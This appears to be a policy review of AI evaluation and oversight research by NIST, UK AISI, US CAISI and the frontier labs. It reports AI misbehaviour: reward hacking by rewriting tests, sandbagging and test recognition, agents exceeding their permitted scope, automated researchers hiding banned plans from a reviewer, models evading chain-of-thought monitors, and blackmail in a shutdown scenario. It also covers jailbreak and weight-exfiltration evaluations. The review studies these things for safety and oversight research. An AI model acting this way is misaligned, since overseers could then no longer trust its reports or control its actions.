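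- run each question several times and report the uncertainty
- check an AI marker's judgements against those of people
- keep full records of every run
- try out prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final score

The network calls failure to follow the last practice one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to get a model's best performance. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score goes up, and then reports that score, has tuned the prompt to those particular questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the remaining 20–30% for the final result.

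Following this advice makes the final score less precise. An evaluator with the 100 questions in the earlier example would have only 20 to 30 left for the final score, and the interval for generalized accuracy would widen from ±8 points to between ±14 and ±18. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A small evaluator may still have to choose between a biased score and a very uncertain one. The network leaves open which practices such evaluators should put first, and whether versions of evaluations that use less computing power are good enough.

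### Measuring systems after release

Tests before release may also fail to predict what happens afterwards. Users do things that testers didn't anticipate, companies connect models to other software, and the same request can produce different outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-4, examines this problem through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The workshops included about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies.

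Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up
- human factors: whether people find it transparent and its outputs good
- security: whether it resists attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

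Loss of control has no category of its own. An agent's failure to follow instructions could count as a functionality failure, alongside ordinary bugs. Rao and colleagues mention that deceptive behaviour is difficult to identify, apparently as a security issue.

The workshops identified more problems than methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, trusted guidelines were lacking, and they did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Detailed monitoring can also invade users' privacy. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored.

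Access is another obstacle, particularly for governments. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Outside monitors will often lack such samples too, because developers hold the data.

### Leaving the standard to others

NIST usually hands its measurement methods to standards bodies led by the private sector rather than turning them into rules. For AI, it has started writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it makes as thorough as it can with help from interested parties and then submits to the normal standards process. Companies can then revise a full draft instead of writing one from scratch.

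The first two topics are testing and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST wanted its testing draft to be a general framework for choosing tests to suit a particular system, and to fit with current and future standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. It accepted comments on the outline until September 2025. In August 2026 it published a separate draft with a similar aim, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation would follow four stages to assemble its own set of tests. The framework covers everything from simple statistical models to agents, which is convenient for a company that wants one procedure, but it is too general to show which test would reveal a particular danger.

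Much of the collaborative work takes place in NIST's AI consortium, which the agency renamed and reorganised in May 2026. NIST lists six task groups:

- AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft, which works on the testing standard
- Annotation for AI Risks and Validity, which supports tools for assessing risks and impacts in NIST's ARIA programme
- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods, which identifies gaps and open questions in evaluation science
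- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), which works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack
- AI Documentation Cards, which writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests
- Chemical and Biological Security, which shares methods for measuring risks in those fields

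ARIA goes beyond benchmarks by combining model testing with red-teaming and field tests, in which people use a system in realistic conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Four of the six groups deal mainly with measurement or documentation, and the other two with weapons risks and with making language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts. None has alignment as its stated purpose, although BENGAL's work on flawed reasoning might help alignment researchers.

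### Can measurement show that a model is aligned?

The main objection to this approach is that measuring a model's capabilities precisely does not show how it will behave. A model that can break into a server may never try to without permission, while a less capable one may try often. Better statistics on their ability to break in would not show which model is more likely to try.

Tests of how a model tends to behave have limits too. If a model does nothing forbidden in 1,000 such tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks would misbehave in about 3,000 of them. Worse, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test and behaves well only then, the 0.3% limit does not apply to real use, and running more tests would not fix this.

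In its guidance, the network acknowledges that models may change their behaviour when something in the input suggests a test. It treats this as a threat to external validity, meaning whether results carry over to real conditions, and asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test. But it warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that how to quantify this is still an open research question. The guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although the network may add them later. The network also acknowledges that automatic marking can lead evaluators to test what is easy for a machine to score. Alignment seems likely to be neglected as a result.

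UK AISI's autonomous systems team plans to go further by running propensity evaluations and studying *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its abilities or behaviour during tests. The team is considering three scenarios in which a model might misbehave too rarely for a small sample to catch, misbehave only after the date when pre-release testing would have ended, or deliberately underperform when it detects an evaluation. Repeating the tests more times would help only with the first scenario.

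Defenders of measurement science can reply that no claim about alignment can be checked without valid measurement. If a lab says a new training method has halved deception, somebody has to define deception, show that the test detects it, and work out whether the drop could be due to chance. UK AISI's cheating study supports this reply. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when the institute asked them about it, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Anyone who had relied on the models' answers or their reasoning would have underestimated the problem. The institute instead had an AI monitor read the full record of each model's actions, and checked the monitor against cases of cheating found by hand.

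The reply shows that alignment research needs measurement, but not that the standards agencies' current tools are enough. Cheating in a cyber test leaves a record that people can check, but a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may leave no such record, and its outputs would then look the same as an aligned model's. One possible way round this is to use information from the model's reasoning and internal activations. Keller and colleagues list as an open question when this can give more reliable measurements than outputs alone, and UK AISI plans to compare probes with methods that use only what a model writes. Interpretability, usually considered a priority of the labs, would then become a measuring instrument. Like any other instrument, it would need validating, in this case on examples where researchers already know whether the model was deceiving them. Such examples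 are hard to obtain except by building deceptive models on purpose.

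## Misuse and national security testing in government agendas

Governments have built much of their testing around misuse, which avoids much of the difficulty that deceptive models create. The evaluator tells the model to do something harmful and sees whether it can, so what the model would have chosen to do matters less. A model could still fail on purpose, but if it succeeds, the evaluator can interpret the result without guessing at the model's intentions.

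### From a threat to a test

A government may worry that criminals will use AI agents to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. To test for this risk, evaluators begin with a *threat scenario*, which sets out who the attackers are, what skills and money they have, and whom they could harm. The AI Security Institute works on its cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The choice of attacker affects the test because an unskilled gang might gain abilities it lacks, whereas a foreign intelligence service already has experts and would mainly gain speed.

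Evaluators then look for the *bottleneck*, the missing capability that limits the attacker most. The gang may be able to buy stolen passwords and write its own ransom demand, but have nobody who can get from one compromised computer to the servers that hold patient records. An AI agent with this skill would make the attack possible, whereas help with polishing the ransom demand would hardly change anything.

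The next step is to write tasks that require the bottleneck capability. Automated tasks are quick to run on a new model but often understate what it can do. UK AISI therefore also uses "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly and measure how little human input it needs to finish a task.

The results need a human baseline. To judge whether an agent could replace an expert, evaluators can time experts on the same tasks. UK AISI did this for over a third of one set of cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those six under timed conditions. The baseline is therefore weakest for the hardest tasks, which matter most for evaluating the latest models.

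To test whether AI helps novices, evaluators need to compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. If 12 out of 40 people finish a task with the model and 4 out of 40 finish it without, the *uplift* from AI is 20 percentage points. Without the second group, evaluators would credit the model with everything the first group could have found with a search engine. UK AISI's agenda proposes such studies for cyber and criminal misuse.

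The final step is to judge the real risk. Evaluators have to consider whether the gang could get hold of the model, whether safeguards would stop it, how many hospitals are as poorly defended as the test network, and whether anyone would notice the attack in time. UK AISI is developing frameworks for this step, but the judgement still depends heavily on expert opinion.

The judgement is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. An evaluator can build a fake network and let an agent attack it from start to finish, but cannot let anyone make a dangerous pathogen to see whether AI helps, so biological evaluations have to test parts of the process or use harmless substitutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers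 on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. These findings are worrying, but they do not show that a non-expert could complete every step of a biological attack.

### The UK's misuse research

UK AISI's cyber misuse team also tries to reduce the risk by creating sets of prompts that are harmful or harmless on balance, which developers can use to decide what a model should refuse. This is difficult because a defender looking for a flaw in a company's software may ask the same questions as an attacker. The team is also working on ways to give defenders access to powerful models before attackers get it.

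AISI has published some of its work on dual-use science. In October 2026 it reported on protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to these tools gives less protection.

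The institute works on criminal misuse with the Home Office and law enforcement. In one test, it wrote requests for help with crimes, some openly criminal and some with possible legitimate uses, and reworded them to produce a large dataset. It gave these requests to various models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that the test measured only compliance with single text requests. A long, detailed answer could still be wrong or no more useful than a web page. In early 2026, the institute published a framework for measuring how much models can assist in three more complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

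A separate team studies safeguards. A government needs this work as well as capability tests, because testing a model with its safeguards off shows what someone could do after getting past them, but not how hard that would be. The team attacks models with automated methods and specialist human jailbreakers. It tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers.

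Safeguards have improved. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the time the institute's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. But the team eventually found a way past some safeguard in every system it tested. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Needing several hours of expert work is a real obstacle to a casual criminal, but a much smaller one if the work can be automated.

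### A simulated attack on a company

Many cyber evaluations are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many computers.

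The institute therefore built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent can attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that an agent must complete 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. The agent begins with access to the network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

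In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system and which no model had solved before. That is better evidence of progress, and so is the institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. In November, it had estimated 8 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

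Both ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. In April the institute concluded that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it then built harder ones. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A US security company helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers did not plant a route through the network, so a model had to find its own.

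Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two such models had solved it. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

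| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
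| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute reported that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

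This does not prove that AI can break into any well-defended company. The developer had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff watching it, and the institute had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

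The institute nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human expert could improve the results. The models may therefore be more capable than the test showed, even though a real attack would be harder than the test.

Private evaluators' results are more uneven. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for labs and governments, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but hardly better at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". But the evasion scores suggest that Zero Energy, where nobody was watching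 the network, measured the skills on which GPT-6 Astra had improved most. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders, which UK AISI plans to add.

### How the US centre tests models

The US centre signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, new agreements extended the testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

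Under these agreements the centre can test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not break the total down by type of risk. Developers often give the centre versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards.

Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. NIST also directs the centre to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators there could presumably check a model's answers against secret information about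 weapons, which they could not share with an ordinary contractor or put in a public benchmark.

Besides looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems, the centre checks them for signs of foreign influence and tracks how widely people use them and how they compare with American ones. In July 2026, it and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 with their safeguards disabled. On a benchmark of 41 known browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

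The result shows that US models were well ahead, which matters for competition. It also matters for misuse, because a model that anyone could soon download was able to attack a small, weakly defended network about three months after the first closed model did so. Kimi K3's average was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 in April. Before the Kimi test, the AI Security Institute had estimated that leading open-weight models (those whose weights are public) were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that estimate is right, safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months, which may still give defenders time to prepare.

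The US centre's role became less certain in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order of 2 June authorised the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered" and to set up a voluntary review of them before release. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, has only a consultative role in developing the classified testing process.

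Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews while the government implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about these reports (Budd (2026)), and Congressman Ro Khanna asked in August why the centre had removed documentation about its testing agreements (Khanna (2026)). The centre published its Kimi K3 assessment in July, so any pause either ended quickly or did not apply to all foreign models. Even so, more testing of American models may now take place out of public view.

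### Why governments find misuse easier to study

Misuse fits the way governments already deal with crime and national security. A ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, is already a crime with victims and perpetrators. Officials can base a realistic test on past attacks, and the result is clear because the AI agent either takes over the simulated network or does not. A researcher testing whether a model is aligned has no equivalent event to look for.

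Government agencies can also act on the results. When UK AISI announced the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they could not protect. This advice could be useful without anyone changing an AI model or getting a developer's permission. If the institute had found that a model tended to deceive its users, only the developer could have changed it.

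It also helps that security agencies have secret information about attackers' methods and targets that labs and universities cannot easily get. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among measures to improve AI security. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence with labs, because labs face foreign states that no company can deal with alone. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they acknowledge that some of their other recommendations could bring those companies business.

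These advantages may weaken as agents become more common. RAND observed one AI model exploiting progress another model had already made in an attack, and warned that this could make it harder to work out who was responsible.

### When the AI is the attacker

A misuse scenario involves a person who wants to cause harm and uses AI as a tool. Someone worried about loss of control could object that this leaves out the most dangerous case, in which an AI system attacks without being asked. UK AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack its ranges, so the results don't show how often it would attack on its own initiative.

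The same tests can still provide evidence about both dangers. If a model cannot take over a network when evaluators have removed its safeguards, given it a large budget and told it to attack, it is unlikely to do so unprompted. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument, for use in a safety case that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The institute's planned test of whether AI could steal a frontier lab's weights may also use cyber ranges.

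But the inability argument works only as long as models fail. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range every time, so a developer could no longer use that range to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer would instead have to argue that the model would not attack or that control measures would stop it. More misuse tests of the same kind would not establish either claim, although they can reveal bad behaviour by accident. OpenAI says that UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope during one routine cyber evaluation.

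Loss of control also requires some different tests. An agent working inside an AI company would already have legitimate access to some systems and might try to hide an attack among its ordinary tasks. UK AISI has built an evaluation in which a model has to copy weights secretly while doing legitimate work overseen by an AI monitor. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, so alignment researchers are not the only people concerned about AI as an attacker.

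Safeguards against misuse carry over less well than capability tests do to agents that act on their own. Refusal training and account bans are meant to stop a malicious user, and there may not be one when an agent acts on its own. Monitoring can help in both cases, but only if it covers what the agent does as well as what people ask it to do.

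## Alignment, interpretability and scalable oversight in the labs' agendas

Frontier labs study misuse too, but their research plans give at least as much space to agents that act against instructions. Labs can also retrain a model to see whether the problem goes away, which a government tester cannot do with a company's model.

### What the labs plan to study

In its 2025 list of recommended research directions, Anthropic considers a hard question: what would make it reasonable to widely deploy a model that is capable of extreme harm but generally avoids causing it in laboratory tests? Anthropic describes three possible grounds for confidence: lack of dangerous abilities, alignment and control. At the time, Anthropic thought AI systems did not pose catastrophic risks mainly because they lacked the ability, but the Zero Energy results have since weakened that argument.

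Most of the list concerns the other two. Anthropic wants measures of alignment that go beyond "relatively surface-level properties", and ways to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. It also suggests research on anomaly detection, which would flag unusual activity inside a model even if nobody knew in advance what a dangerous failure would look like.

Google DeepMind's plan gives misuse a larger role. Shah, Irpan and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Against misuse, they propose to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep them from attackers through security, access restrictions, monitoring and changes to the model. Against misalignment, they propose to train the model well, using AI to help judge its outputs, and to limit the damage through monitoring and access controls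 if that training fails. They also outline how developers could combine these measures into safety cases. Much of this plan overlaps with the work of government testing institutes.

OpenAI's statements from 2026 are closer to operating rules than to research questions, and several followed failures of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on the failures. In the same month, July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

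By late September OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) could continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases but cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The company therefore depends heavily on monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and recommends training frontier models without live internet access.

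### How feedback training leads to reward hacking

A raw language model only continues text, so developers train it further on feedback. In the standard method, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To use AI feedback, developers replace the person with a model that judges answers against written principles. A coding agent's score may instead come from automatic tests or an AI grader that reads a record of the agent's work.

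Reward hacking can arise when cheating earns a higher score than honest work. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts the result. An honest repair works 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. The agent can also rewrite the tests so that they always pass. If the grader detects this 20% of the time and gives no reward, cheating earns 0.8 on average, although the program is still broken. The training algorithm uses only the rewards, so once the agent discovers this trick, training will reinforce it.

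Developers can catch more of the cheating or penalise it. Without a penalty, honest work scores higher on average only if the grader catches more than 40% of cheating attempts. If the agent loses a point each time it is caught, cheating scores 1 − 2p on average, where p is the chance of detection, and honest work scores higher once p is above 20%. But the penalty applies only to cheating that the grader detects, so it can also train the agent to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

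According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend both cleaning up training tasks, using AI agents and manual checks, and penalising models that try to exploit their test environment. OpenAI also says automated graders should not see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Monitors search this text for signs of cheating. If graders saw it too, training could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat.

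OpenAI accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) of some recent models during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Cheating is difficult to catch when the work is too complex for the grader to check. Researchers at OpenAI proposed *debate* as a solution in 2018, and UK AISI now studies its theory. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher, lists debate as one of several examples of scalable oversight.

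Suppose a strong model does a calculation with 50,000 steps and reports the answer. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, can check any one step but doesn't have time to check them all. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, claims that the answer is wrong. The judge asks the first copy for its result at the halfway point and asks the critic whether that result is correct. If the critic accepts it, the alleged mistake must be in the second half; otherwise it must be in the first half. The judge repeats the question on the disputed half. After at most 16 rounds, one step is left, which the judge checks.

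If the first copy's answer is false, at least one of its steps must be wrong, and a competent critic can point the judge to it. If the critic is lying, it will end up disputing a correct step. Developers can reward whichever copy wins, so that training favours true claims even though the judge could not have checked the whole calculation.

A calculation is unusually easy to judge, whereas a dispute over whether a software design is wise may not come down to one checkable step. A dishonest debater might construct a long argument with a flaw that its opponent cannot find, and a judge who is swayed by confident prose will reward persuasion instead of truth. The two copies may also share a blind spot or cooperate against the judge. Anthropic raises a similar concern that a monitor might collude with the model it watches.

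Anthropic also recommends research on training strong models with weak supervision, without first improving that supervision. It cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 with oversight from the much weaker GPT-2. A strong model trained this way could learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes, but the hope is that it learns the intended task and does it better than the supervisor.

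### Automating the repair of known failures

Some failures are easier to grade, and Anthropic has started to automate the search for ways to fix them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for ways to fix ten such failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. UK AISI would probably count jailbreaks as a safeguards problem, so the list shows how broadly a lab can use the term "alignment".

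Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could see each other's results, but they could not see the test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving the model on one benchmark and neglecting the others. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following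 instructions.

The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

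Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. The difference in cost may matter more for how labs organise research. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

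In a smaller experiment, closer to what a lab would do with a new product, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had chosen its data to raise this score, so the result may exaggerate how well aligned the model was in general.

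The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was banned. None of the methods the study reported came from a cheating attempt, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

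Automation may work much less well where nobody has a reliable benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if the AI systems doing this research don't sabotage it, they could produce a convincing safety argument with a systematic error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A lab would then release a misaligned model believing it was safe.

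Chen and colleagues limit their claims to well-characterised failures for the same reason. Their success also makes evaluation science more valuable to alignment researchers. If agents can fix whatever a good benchmark measures with few resources, more of the remaining difficulty is in building benchmarks that measure the right thing, which standards agencies and testing institutes specialise in.

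### A setback for reading written reasoning

Monitoring a model's chain of thought has been one of the labs' most practical oversight methods, because the chain of thought is ordinary text that a monitor can read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released alongside GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the method works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast, a news site, reports that the model's score for controlling its chain of thought was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. A model with this control can leave out the information a monitor is meant to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

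OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in apparently unrelated text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The loss of monitorability makes that figure hard to interpret, because if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags because it revealed less, even if it behaved no better.

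The decline was partly expected. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI says that preserving this kind of monitoring is still a core research goal, but that the results show a need for alignment audits that do not depend on what a model writes.

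### From activations to a claim about behaviour

Interpretability could provide such methods. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers have to translate them and show that the translation is correct before using it to explain what the model does.

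Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic did all three in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026. Their translation method, the "Jacobian lens", measures what each activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h would change the final activations, and averaged this over 1,000 text samples:

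J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words give a rough, readable description of what the model is representing at that point. For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" came near the top just before the model gave that answer.

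This could have been a coincidence, or the word could have been a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the model. The researchers therefore replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then tested whether these patterns had a special role by splitting the model's full representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part typically contained only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from reactivating the lens patterns, its effect in this experiment fell to zero. This is good evidence that what the model can report depends on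 a small set of internal patterns. The researchers compare these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to conscious thought in people, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) applies the lens to a safety test. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but before it wrote anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

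Sonnet 4.5 would have received a perfect score on a test based on outputs alone. Anthropic concludes only that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing "fictional" may have affected more than that recognition, so the experiment does not prove that the model would blackmail a real executive.

The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a naturally misaligned model may be harder to read.

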